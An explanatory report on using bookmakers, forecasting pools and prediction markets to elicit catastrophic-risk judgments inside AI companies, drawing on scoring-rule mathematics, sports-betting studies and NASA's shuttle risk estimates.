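# Bookmakers, pools and exchanges for eliciting AI risk judgments inside AI companies

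## How bookmakers, pools and exchanges turn private beliefs into a probability

Bookmakers, pools and exchanges turn people's differing private beliefs about an uncertain event into one probability. A bookmaker posts odds and takes bets at them. A pool combines many people's stakes or stated probabilities by a rule. An exchange, or prediction market, lets people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and observers read a contract's price as the event's probability. Gamblers and traders worked out most of these arrangements, and organisations later borrowed them to forecast sales, product launches and foreign crises.

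Companies that build advanced AI models face the same problem more acutely, because their decisions about releasing a model depend on how likely it is to cause serious harm, and often only a handful of employees have seen the best evidence. As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have published an account of running an internal market on catastrophic risk. The evidence from AI companies consists of staff surveys, employees' bets on public exchanges, and proposals, so this report has to rely heavily on the older record from sport, business, intelligence and spaceflight.

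### Who sets the number and who can lose by it

A bookmaker accepts bets and pays the winners out of their own funds, so a wrong price costs the bookmaker money. Many organisations instead appoint a person, an office or an AI model to state the official probability, and this designated odds-setter usually takes no bets. If informed people think an event has a 30% chance and a bookmaker quotes 5%, they will bet until the bookmaker either moves the price or runs out of money. An odds-setter who takes no bets can publish the same 5% for years without losing money.

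The word "pool" can mean a betting pool or a forecasting pool. In a betting pool, or parimutuel, such as those at racecourses, all stakes go into one pot and the winners share it in proportion to what they staked. The odds depend on how the money is split among the possible outcomes. In a forecasting pool, which researchers also call a prediction poll, people state probabilities without staking anything. An organiser combines the probabilities by a formula and scores each person once the outcome is known.

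Exchanges come in two designs. On an order book, traders post offers to buy and sell, and the operator matches them without taking any risk. An automated market maker is a program that, like a bookmaker, always quotes a price, and it uses a formula to adjust that price as people trade. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, a survey of these mechanisms, point out that even a lone trader can trade with an automated market maker, but that its operator often loses money by providing this service.

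| Structure | Who sets the number | Who can lose money by it | Who usually sees what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | The bookmaker, adjusting to bets | The bookmaker and the bettors | Everyone sees the odds; only the bookmaker sees the bets |
| Designated odds-setter | The appointee | Nobody directly | Whoever receives the official estimate |
| Betting pool | The bettors, by how they divide their money | The bettors, to one another | Everyone sees the running odds; the final odds appear when betting closes |
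| Forecasting pool | The participants, through a formula | Nobody, though poor forecasters miss out on prizes | The organiser sees every report; others may see only the combined figure |
| Order-book exchange | The traders | The traders, to one another | Everyone sees prices; the operator sees who traded |
| Automated market maker | The traders, through a formula | The traders, and the operator up to a cap | Everyone sees the price; the operator sees who traded |

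### One question and three engineers

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a model will cause a reportable security incident within 90 days. Three engineers who know the system well put the chance at 2%, 5% and 30%. Nobody else can tell whether the third engineer has found a flaw that her colleagues missed or is a pessimist.

Before anyone states a number, the company has to decide who will rule on the answer, a step forecasters call resolution. Security questions can be hard to resolve. In *Betting on Cyber*, a proposal for a cybersecurity forecasting platform, Brooks and Rosenzweig (2021) imagine asking in January 2015 whether the Chinese government would launch a cyberattack on a US government system that year. In June 2015 the public learned of a huge theft of security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management. The theft doesn't clearly settle the question, because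 the intruders may have got in during 2014, the Obama administration never officially blamed China, and people disagree about whether espionage counts as an attack. The engineers' question has the same problems. An intruder might get in on day 80 and go unnoticed until day 120, and "reportable" depends on which regulator's rules apply. Brooks and Rosenzweig suggest tighter wording, a delay of perhaps six months before the ruling, and a judge or panel if those fail.

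### The forecasting pool: why an honest report scores best

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". His *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a score that squares the gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his score ran from 0 to 2. The version most people now use for yes-or-no questions counts only one side and runs from 0 to 1. A lower score is better in both versions.

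Squaring is what makes honesty pay. Let q be the probability that a person believes and r the one she reports. She expects a score of (1 − r)² with probability q, and r² with probability 1 − q. Multiplied out, that comes to:

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

She cannot change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second is zero when she reports what she believes and grows as her report moves away from that belief in either direction. An engineer who believes the probability is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if she reports it honestly. If she says 5% to fit in with a colleague, her expected score worsens to 0.2725.

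Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than the one the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the company penalised the gap between report and outcome without squaring it, the 30% engineer would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4r, so her best report would be zero. More generally, Wang and Yu (2026) note in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* that a penalty on the absolute gap draws out a person's median. For any yes-or-no event less likely than not, the median is "no".

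The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cares about nothing except her expected score. Brooks and Rosenzweig propose cash prizes for the top three scorers every six months. Under such prizes the guarantee fails, because a forecaster in the middle of the table gains by reporting a bold number and hoping to be lucky. One question is also weak evidence of who was right. If no incident occurs, the engineers score 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.09, and the pessimist looks worst, although an event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time. Only a long run of questions can show calibration, meaning that the events a person puts at 10% happen about one time in ten.

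After collecting three honest reports, the organiser still has to choose a formula for combining them. The simple average of 2%, 5% and 30% is 12.3%. The other common choice is the geometric mean of the odds. The organiser turns each probability into odds by dividing it by one minus itself, which gives 0.0204, 0.0526 and 0.4286, then multiplies the three together, takes the cube root (0.0772) and converts back to a probability. The result is 7.2%, about two-fifths lower than the simple average of the same reports.

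*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves that every proper scoring rule has its own matching way of pooling forecasts. The simple average matches the Brier score. The geometric method matches the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues that researchers have somewhat overlooked the geometric method. An organiser can use these matches to find the formula consistent with a score, but the source of the disagreement is a better guide to which formula to use. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the geometric method is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. If only the 30% engineer has seen the flaw, that condition fails, the right answer is somewhere near 30%, and both formulas give her too little weight.

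Some forecasting tournaments also "extremize", which means multiplying the average of the forecasters' log odds by a number above 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites studies in which this improved scores. The rationale is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its typical member. When the estimated risk is small, extremizing moves it closer to zero. A multiplier of 1.5 would lower the engineers' 7.2% to 2.1%, and a company should want strong evidence from similar questions before applying this to its own safety estimates.

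### The betting pool

Each engineer now gets 100 tokens and divides them between Yes and No in proportion to their belief. They put 2, 5 and 30 tokens on Yes and the rest on No. Of the 300 tokens in the pot, 37 are on Yes, so the implied probability is 37/300, or 12.3%, which is again the simple average.

If the incident happens, the 300 tokens in the pool are divided among the 37 winning tokens, which pays 8.1 for each. The engineer who estimated 30% collects 243 tokens, and her colleagues collect 16 and 41. If it does not happen, her colleagues collect 112 and 108, and she collects 80. The organiser pays out exactly what came in, so it cannot lose money.

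The price matches the simple average because of how the engineers split their tokens. They split them as a bettor would to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that when everyone bets this way, the market price equals the average belief weighted by each person's money. With equal money it is the plain average, which *Condorcet Markets* (2023) also proves. People with more money therefore have more influence on the price. If the 30% engineer had 300 tokens, the price would rise to 19.4%. If she had 20, because she joined last month and has had no chance to win more, it would drop to 5.9%.

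Another problem with betting pools is that nobody knows the final odds when they bet, because later bets change them. Someone with private knowledge therefore does best to wait until the last moment, which is bad for a company that wants an early warning.

### The exchange

On an order book, the engineers trade with one another. A contract pays 1 token if the incident happens and nothing otherwise. If all three are Kelly bettors with 100 tokens each, supply equals demand at a price of 0.123. The engineer whose estimate is 30% buys about 163 contracts from her two colleagues for 20 tokens. Each engineer ends up in the same position as in the betting pool.

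That result requires traders to keep adjusting until the market clears, which may never happen with three people. If the 30% engineer offers to pay 0.08, the 5% engineer accepts, and trading then stops, the published probability is 8%. This is the thin-market problem, in which so few people trade that one of them can move the price, or nobody trades at all. Chen and Pennock describe a further obstacle, the no-trade theorem of the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey. One trader's gain on an order book is another's loss, so a fully rational trader with no motive besides profit should wonder what the other person knows and decline the trade.

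The economist Robin Hanson's answer was to have the operator pay for the information. His market scoring rules begin with one posted probability. Anyone may replace it with their own, provided they agree to pay the previous forecaster's score and receive the score for their new figure. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) describes the result as a market maker when many people trade and a simple scoring rule when few do. The logarithmic market scoring rule is the version that uses the logarithmic score, and its operator can run it as an ordinary market with a cost formula. If traders hold Y contracts on Yes and N on No, the cost function is:

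C(Y, N) = b · ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trader who changes the totals pays the new value of C minus the old one. The price of Yes is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, so the prices of Yes and No always add up to 1. The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price.

With b = 100, the operator sets an opening price of 5% by starting the count at Y = 0 and N = 294.4, which makes C equal to 299.6. The engineer who believes the probability is 30% buys Yes contracts, each slightly more expensive than the last, until the price reaches 30%. Her 209.7 contracts raise C to 330.1 and cost her the difference, about 30.5 tokens. If the incident happens, she collects 209.7 tokens, a profit of 179, and otherwise she loses the 30.5 she paid.

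By her own estimate, she does best to stop at 30%, where her expected profit is 32 tokens. Stopping at 15% would earn her 25 on average, and going on to 50% would earn 24. Stopping at her true belief is best because the market is based on the logarithmic score, which is proper.

The operator's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, a paper on pricing combined bets, write it as b times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price, for the outcome that happened. Because the closing price cannot exceed 1, an operator with b = 100 and a 5% opening can lose at most 100 · ln(20), about 300 tokens, if the incident happens, and about 5 tokens if it does not. Accounts of the rule often give the maximum loss as b · ln(2), which is 69 tokens here, but that holds only when the market opens at 50%. Opening at the operator's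 real belief still gives a lower loss on average, as Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. An operator who believes the probability is 5% expects to lose at most about 20 tokens, even if traders end up certain of the outcome.

None of this ensures that the final price is a sensible blend of beliefs. Suppose each engineer has 100 tokens, trades once and learns nothing from the others' trades. If they trade in the order 2%, 5%, 30%, the market closes at 30%. In the reverse order it closes at 4.1%, because the last two run out of tokens pushing the price back down. Real traders can trade more than once and learn from each other's trades. Still, for a question that only three people understand, the closing price may mostly reflect who traded last and how many tokens they had.

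Chen and Pennock (2010) called the logarithmic rule the standard automated market maker for prediction markets and listed Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users. They added that choosing b is "more art than science". In *Arithmancer*, Goldhaber and Rogers released code for a version they had tested as a company's internal decision market. The big public exchanges use order books instead. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) gives three reasons: an automated market maker needs an upfront subsidy for every question, its operator cannot change the formula after opening, and US derivatives rules assume order books. These objections matter less to a company that has only twenty questions and a budget for the subsidies.

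### How a bookmaker would react

Suppose a human bookmaker replaces the formula and also quotes 5%, and the engineer who believes 30% stakes the same 30.5 tokens. At a fixed price of 0.05, she buys 610 contracts, compared with 209.7 from the automated market maker. The bookmaker has taken in 30.5 tokens and owes 610 if the incident happens.

A competent bookmaker would protect against this by selling her a small number of contracts at 5%, then quoting a new price before selling more. How far the price should move depends on who she is. Hanson describes a market maker's main task as working out what a trade reveals, since a person who buys has probably seen that the price is too low. Suppose the bookmaker thinks an engineer on this team is four times as likely to ask for such a bet if an incident is coming as if it is not. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, and the new quote is about 17%. A bet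 of the same size from someone in catering might not move the quote at all. The formula responds identically to both bets, so the bookmaker has an advantage here.

The bookmaker will also look for bets on the other side to cover the 610 contracts. At the new quote, No costs 0.83, which both of the other engineers think is a good price, but they have only 200 tokens between them. Even if they spent all of it, the bookmaker would lose about 380 tokens if the incident happened, more than the automated market maker's worst case. A bookmaker who expects this will set low betting limits or refuse the engineer's bets altogether, as sports bookmakers often do with well-informed customers. The bookmaker will still have seen what she wanted to buy, and can choose whether to adjust the published odds in response.

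Evidence from public exchanges suggests that people who post prices protect themselves from better-informed traders. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, studied 738,393 trades on Polymarket, a large public exchange, in contracts on whether bitcoin would go up or down over five minutes. Traders who regularly posted prices for others to accept made 91.4% of their profit from holding contracts until the outcome, rather than from buying and selling along the way. In the paper's model, informed traders trade against any posted price that news is about to make wrong, so the people who post prices learn to set them where informed traders have no reason to trade. The informed traders then move to an automated market maker, if one exists. That last step is theoretical because the data include no automated market maker, and five-minute bitcoin bets are very different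 from bets on a security incident. If the model applies more widely, a company that wants its insiders' knowledge has to be willing to lose money to them.

A designated odds-setter has no such decision to make. The head of security might listen to all three engineers and write down 5%. The engineer who puts the probability at 30% could object in a meeting, but she would have nothing to buy.

### Three tests

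Whether any of these structures is worth using inside a company depends on whether it resists manipulation, brings out what insiders know, and still works when people worry about their careers.

People can manipulate either the published probability or the event itself. Price manipulation means betting or reporting to move the published probability rather than to be accurate. Suppose a manager privately agrees with the engineer who estimates 30% but wants the model released. On the automated market maker, pushing the price from 30% back to 5% would take 179 tokens up front and, by the manager's own estimate, lose 32 of them on average. With b = 10 the expected loss would be 3 tokens, so a company that chooses a small b to save money also makes its risk estimate cheap to manipulate. In a forecasting pool, the manager needs no money. Reporting 0.1% instead of an honest 30% as one of the three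 forecasts would lower the simple average from 12.3% to 2.4% and the geometric figure from 7.2% to 1.0%.

A subtler form is bluffing. Chen and Pennock explain that the logarithmic market rewards honesty from a person who trades once, but someone who can trade repeatedly may mislead the others first and profit from their mistakes later. Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' evidence is related. Theorists have found that trading honestly at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium if the traders' evidence is related only through the outcome, but is not an equilibrium if their evidence is independent.

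Outcome manipulation means changing the event itself to win a bet on it. Chen and Pennock's example is a software developer who bets on a delivery date and then works to win the bet. The problem is worse in security, where an engineer with 209.7 Yes contracts has a reason to leave a hole unpatched, and a manager who holds No contracts has a reason to decide that a borderline incident was not reportable. Researchers have designed payments that remove this incentive, but in the worst case their cost grows in proportion to the number of participants.

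A forecasting mechanism can draw on insider knowledge if the person who has seen a flaw has a reason to reveal it and the published probability moves when she does. Brooks and Rosenzweig think privileged information could benefit a forecasting platform, although trading on it would be an offence on a stock exchange. They also warn that outsiders could infer secrets from the forecasts. A company faces the same trade-off, because the more its internal price reflects what insiders know, the more a leak of that price would reveal.

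Career incentives are the rewards and penalties a person expects at work for stating one probability rather than another. They can lead people to misreport their beliefs even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the company pays each forecaster 100 tokens minus 100 times their Brier score. If the engineer who believes the probability is 30% reports 5%, she gives up 6.25 tokens on average. Now suppose her manager has told the board 5%, and she loses standing worth half a token to her for every percentage point she reports above that. Her best report is then 5%, and the record doesn't show that she disagrees. If she loses only a quarter of a token per point, her best report is 17.5%, which looks like moderate concern but is neither her belief nor her manager's figure.

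Multiplying the payments by ten would bring her back up to 27.5% even with the half-token penalty. Anonymity might do the same for less money, and Brooks and Rosenzweig would let participants use handles that the public cannot trace. Anonymity works less well in a small group, because if only three people understand a question and one of them pushes the price from 5% to 30%, the other two know who bought.

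## Sports betting: the same events priced by all three structures

Bookmakers, betting pools and exchanges have all priced horse races and football matches for years, often with better-informed people among the bettors. Stable staff were the classic insiders. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, recounts the economist Nicholas Crafts's 1985 description of them as low-paid workers who topped up their wages by betting and had the most useful information about horses that had never raced or were returning from injury.

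### A bookmaker who expects insiders

Between 1991 and 1993 the economist Hyun Song Shin worked out how a bookmaker should set odds when some customers already know the result. The following example illustrates the version in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (1992). Suppose two horses run, a favourite with a 90% chance of winning and a longshot with a 10% chance. Customers stake 1,000 in total, including 50 from insiders who know the winner but whom the bookmaker can't identify. Shin assumed that the public splits its money in line with the horses' true chances, so of the other 950, 855 goes on the favourite and 95 on the longshot.

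Fair odds would return 1.11 for each 1 staked on the favourite and 10 for each 1 staked on the longshot, including the stake. If the favourite wins, the bookmaker owes 1.11 on 905 of stakes (the public's 855 plus the insiders' 50), or 1,006. If the longshot wins, the bookmaker owes 10 on 145 of stakes, or 1,450. The average loss is 50 per race, and races won by the longshot account for 45 of it.

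The bookmaker therefore shortens both horses' odds, but shortens the longshot's much more. One divided by the odds is a horse's price, or implied probability. Competition caps the total of the prices, and the bookmaker chooses the prices that keep the expected payout lowest under that cap. Each price comes out proportional to:

√(z·p + (1 − z)·p²)

Here p is the horse's chance and z is the insiders' share of the money. Without insiders, the expression equals p. When z is 5%, the insider term adds about 6% to the quantity under the root for the favourite and more than 50% for the longshot.

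Shin also assumed that competition drives the bookmaker's average profit to zero, which fixes the odds at 1.083 and 8.12. A member of the public then loses on average 2.5% of the stake by backing the favourite and 19% by backing the longshot. Researchers call this gap the favourite-longshot bias and have found it in racing, tennis and football.

The two prices, 0.923 and 0.123, add up to 1.046, and the excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin. Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, argued that an observer could work backwards from such a margin to the insiders' share. Three other economists, Cain, Law and Peel, later showed how to do it for a single event. With two runners, let S be the sum of the prices and D the difference between them:

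z = (S − 1)(S − D²) / (S(1 − D²))

Substituting 1.046 and 0.800 gives the original 5%. Researchers have used the method widely. For example, *Measurement of insider trading in wagering markets* (Coleman, 2007) applies Shin's measure to 1,796 races in Melbourne.

Whelan objects that real bookmakers make a profit. Flutter, which owns Paddy Power, reported that its British and Irish sportsbook kept 10.7% of stakes in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. The formula attributes the whole margin to insiders, so it gives a positive estimate even when there are none. If the bookmaker in the example faces no insiders and charges the same 4.6% margin on both horses, the estimate is 5.1%.

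| Two-horse race | Odds on favourite | Odds on longshot | Margin | Estimated insider share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair odds | 1.11 | 10.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% insiders, no profit | 1.083 | 8.12 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| No insiders, bookmaker profits | 1.062 | 9.56 | 4.6% | 5.1% |

Whelan then computed z for 84,230 European football matches and about 56,000 professional tennis matches. The estimates averaged 3.5% for football and 5.9% for tennis, and their correlations with the margin were 0.99 and 0.97. These estimates imply that insiders earn implausibly high returns. Someone who knew every football result would earn 176% per bet. Even if the insiders knew only one result in ten and guessed the rest, they would earn about 11% per bet and would have to account for 35% of all the money staked. According to press reports, Starlizard, the best-known professional football betting firm, earns returns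 of 1% to 3%.

This criticism undermines Shin's yardstick but not his reasoning about the longshot. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005), in *Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets*, derived a similar result for competing bookmakers who price each horse separately. In their example, if the public stakes twice as much on a horse as the insiders have to bet, a horse with a 5% chance gets a price of 6.1%. If the public stakes only a tenth as much, the price is 14.9%. The bookmaker posts that price before any insider has bet, purely to protect itself. Inside a company, where most customers would be insiders, a self-funding bookmaker's opening quote could overstate a small risk threefold without anyone having reported a problem.

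### A bookmaker who knows more than the customers

Shin's bookmaker fears better-informed customers, while the bookmaker in Steven Levitt's account forecasts better than the customers do. In American football the usual bet is on whether the favourite wins by more than a set number of points, called the spread. The customer typically stakes 11 to win 10. On the traditional account, bookmakers move the spread until customers have bet equal money on each side. The losing stakes then more than cover the winnings, so the bookmaker profits whichever side wins.

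Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, tested whether bookmakers balance their books. He used data on the number of bets each side attracted in a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 season, in which 285 entrants bet against the spread. He found that bookmakers took large positions instead of balancing their books, predicted games better than the bettors did, and set prices that exploited the bettors' biases.

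To see why this pays, suppose 60% of customers back the favourite whatever the spread is, and the bookmaker sets the spread slightly too high, so that the favourite beats it only 48% of the time. The average bet wins 49.6% of the time instead of 50%, and the bookmaker's profit on each 11 staked rises from 0.50 to 0.58. A customer who always bets on the underdog wins 52% of the time, less than the 52.4% needed to break even, so nobody can make money by correcting the price. In the working-paper version, *How Do Markets Function?* (2003), Levitt reported little evidence of bettors who could systematically beat the bookmaker, even at the distorted prices.

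Paul and Weinbach (2008) noted a common criticism that Levitt relied on a tournament instead of a bookmaker's actual business. Their *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* used betting data from four sportsbooks over the 2004–05 to 2006–07 seasons and found that favourites drew a disproportionate share of the bets, which rose with each extra point of spread. Whelan reports that Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016) found that bets on whether a European football match would have more than 2.5 goals went overwhelmingly to "more", and that bookmakers carried the risk. Koleman Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* examined illegal operations in New York, all of which took substantial risks although they could have hedged cheaply. The larger ones quoted customers different prices based on their betting patterns.

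These studies are good evidence that bookmakers leave their books unbalanced, but weaker evidence of why. A bookmaker who posted an honest forecast and ignored where the money went would also have unbalanced books.

If Levitt is right, a bookmaker's price can hide what the bookmaker knows. Suppose an internal bookmaker privately gives the security incident from the previous section a 30% chance, while everyone else in the company gives it 5%. The bookmaker profits most by keeping the 30% estimate secret and quoting a little above 5%, because colleagues will then pay far more to bet against the incident than the bookmaker thinks those bets are worth.

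### Bookmakers against an exchange

An exchange operator earns commission and has no stake in the outcome. *Prediction accuracy of different market structures* (Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch, 2010) compared bookmakers' odds with prices on a major betting exchange for 5,478 matches in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain over three seasons. The exchange prices predicted results more accurately. Bettors who took a bookmaker's odds whenever they were longer than the exchange's would have earned above-average returns, and in some cases a profit.

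Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams also found, in 2009, that exchange odds were more informative than bookmakers' odds. Their earlier work found a much weaker favourite-longshot bias on the exchange Betfair than among bookmakers. However, *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets* (Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton, 2021) used the first goal of a football match as a clearly identifiable news event and found mispricing on an exchange both before and during matches.

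The exchange's trading rules may not explain all of its lead. Whelan suggests that the lead may reflect a greater presence of informed bettors, who find exchanges more practical because bookmakers restrict them. Exchanges also let them bet against a competitor, which bookmakers' fixed odds do not. These comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of the mechanism and the people it admits. A company that opened an exchange but kept its best-informed staff out should not expect the same advantage.

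### Why insiders bet late in a pool

A betting pool has nobody to shade the price or turn away winners, but it gives insiders a reason to wait, as the previous section mentioned. An insider who bets early moves the publicly displayed odds, others copy the bet, and their money dilutes the insider's winnings. A bookmaker would have fixed the insider's odds when the bet was made.

*The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) proves that when insiders are small and each has private information, there is an equilibrium in which they all wait until the last moment to bet. This is the only equilibrium if their evidence is balanced between the two horses. Large bettors who share the same information bet early, to take the profit before rivals' money shrinks it.

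Because the informed bets arrive together, bettors can't learn from each other's bets, and the final odds don't fully reflect the information in them. In an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), two outcomes are equally likely and each bettor independently picks the correct one two times in three. Suppose nine people split six to three. Each of the three extra bets doubles the odds, so the majority's pick should have a probability of 89%, but the pool's implied probability is 67%. With a single bettor, the pool's implied probability is 100% when it should be 67%. Small pools can therefore overstate what the bettors know, while larger ones can understate it.

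The best recent data fit the timing argument. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) covers every race run by the Japan Racing Association from 2004 to 2023, with odds recorded about every five minutes. Typically, only a quarter of the money had arrived 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half came in the last five minutes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen by 10% in the last five minutes returned about 3.4 yen more per 100 yen bet. At the median odds, that is about 14 times the effect of a 10% difference in the final odds. Odds movements in earlier five-minute windows showed no such pattern in the simple comparison. Bettors could not have exploited the finding, because the final odds appear only after betting closes.

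Late insider money is one of several explanations of the bias. Other economists attribute it to a taste for risk or to people overrating small chances, and Hanyu and colleagues warn that final odds alone may not separate these causes. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) points to the "morning-line" odds that American racetracks publish as a forecast of how the public will bet. These odds have no formal effect on the pool, but they are enough to produce the bias if some bettors simply believe them. A company that announced its official risk estimate before opening an internal pool would invite the same problem.

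One remedy is to keep the closing time uncertain. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect some insiders to bet earlier if the pool might close at any moment, revealing part of what they know. Plott, Wit and Yang ran a laboratory pool with a random close in 2003, but some participants still risked waiting to bet, and some of the bias remained.

### Winning customers and the cost of keeping them

Most online bookmakers cap the stakes of customers who win consistently, or ban them. This protects the bookmaker's profit but limits or excludes the most informative bets. A company would make the same tradeoff if it barred its security team from betting on security incidents because the team knew too much.

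In sports betting, ordinary bettors' losses pay for insiders' winnings. In one of Whelan's models, where ordinary bettors hold roughly accurate beliefs, a bookmaker facing too many insiders does best not to open. An internal market has few ordinary bettors, so the company has to fund the winnings itself, for instance through an automated market maker.

Companies would also find it harder to copy sport's remedy for match-fixing. Italian football has had scandals involving both referees and players, and sports bodies commonly forbid participants to bet on their own competitions. In a company, the same ban would exclude the best-informed people, because the engineers who could cause or prevent an incident usually know most about it. Sport also offers far more events to learn from. It takes about 2,500 games to tell whether favourites beat a spread 48% or 50% of the time, and a company that asks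 twenty questions a year would need more than a century to collect that many.

Some bookmakers do accept winners. Whelan describes how "sharp" firms such as Pinnacle profile their customers and move the odds further when a successful customer bets, much as the imaginary bookmaker in the previous section did with the engineer. A company could easily copy this, but the bookmaker would have to know who was placing each bet, and an employee with bad news about a product may not want anyone at work to know they had placed the bet.

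## NASA's shuttle: failure odds set by managers and by engineers

A sports bookmaker who posts bad odds loses money to customers who know better. NASA's managers were the designated odds-setters for the loss of a space shuttle, but nobody could bet against them, and they were judging how likely their own programme was to fail.

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's 1986 report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have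 launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

### How management arrived at 1 in 100,000

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle, and a leaking seal in one of them destroyed Challenger. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. With two boosters per shuttle, even a rate of 1 in 100 per booster means roughly 1 in 50 per flight.

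NASA replied in a February 1985 document that Ullian's figures came from unmanned rockets. It said that the probability of success for a vehicle with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that NASA relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

NASA needed to estimate the odds of a shuttle failure because the shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium that an accident could scatter. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a 2021 paper by the NASA engineer Jones, recounts how the agency did so. The first study found that boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that the analysts had disregarded their own data, "apparently per sponsor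 direction", and put the rate at around 1 in 100. The Johnson Space Center's internal analysis then put the boosters' failure rate at 1 in 100,000.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that NASA required its analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data, and that the experts' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was not based on formal analysis. Analysts who accepted that estimate still put the risk to the whole shuttle at about one in several thousand. Management's figure for the whole vehicle was therefore more optimistic than the results of studies that used its experts' assumptions.

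NASA had a reason to distrust calculated risks. During the Apollo programme, an analysis had given a Moon mission less than a 5% chance of success. The administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Jones considers that decision the original mistake behind Challenger. Paté-Cornell and Dillon are more sympathetic, because the Apollo analysts had used a cautious value for each part, and the errors compounded into a total that the flights soon contradicted. This was a good reason to improve the calculations, but NASA went on quoting probabilities with hardly any calculation behind them.

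### Three engineers and a manager

The official figure affected decisions. Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city. Senior managers told him not to bother, saying the chance of failure was 1 in 100,000. Ullian put it at about 1 in 100, which he thought justified the charges.

In a lecture published the following year, Feynman (1987) said this dispute made him wonder whether engineers and managers disagreed about other parts of the shuttle. He asked the Marshall Space Flight Center for a meeting with engineers who worked on the main engines, without their managers, but managers came anyway. After two hours of slides, he handed out paper and asked each person to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail.

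Three engineers each wrote that the odds of failure were about 1 in 200. The manager, Mr. Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify them. When Feynman pressed him, he said his confidence was 100%, and Feynman recalls the engineers' jaws dropping. Lovingood then changed his answer to 100% "minus epsilon" and gave epsilon as 1 in 100,000.

This was a small forecasting pool without scores or prizes. It was useful because everyone wrote an answer before hearing anyone else's. The evidence is thin, since it is one investigator's recollection of what four people answered after a disaster. Engineers also did not always agree with each other. In the appendix, Feynman reports that engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated the odds of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

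Lovingood's answer also shows how much one extreme report can shift a pooled estimate of a rare event. The simple average of the four figures is about 1 in 270, close to what the engineers wrote. The geometric method from the first section gives about 1 in 940, so with that method a single manager could have cut the engineers' estimate almost fivefold.

### What 135 flights showed

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if management's estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right.

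NASA later estimated the actual risk using a model that drew on 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimates that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents, by almost a factor of ten overall. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper's account of the figures, which were 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. The published analysis gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. By these estimates, the engineers in 1986 understated the risk by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of ten thousand.

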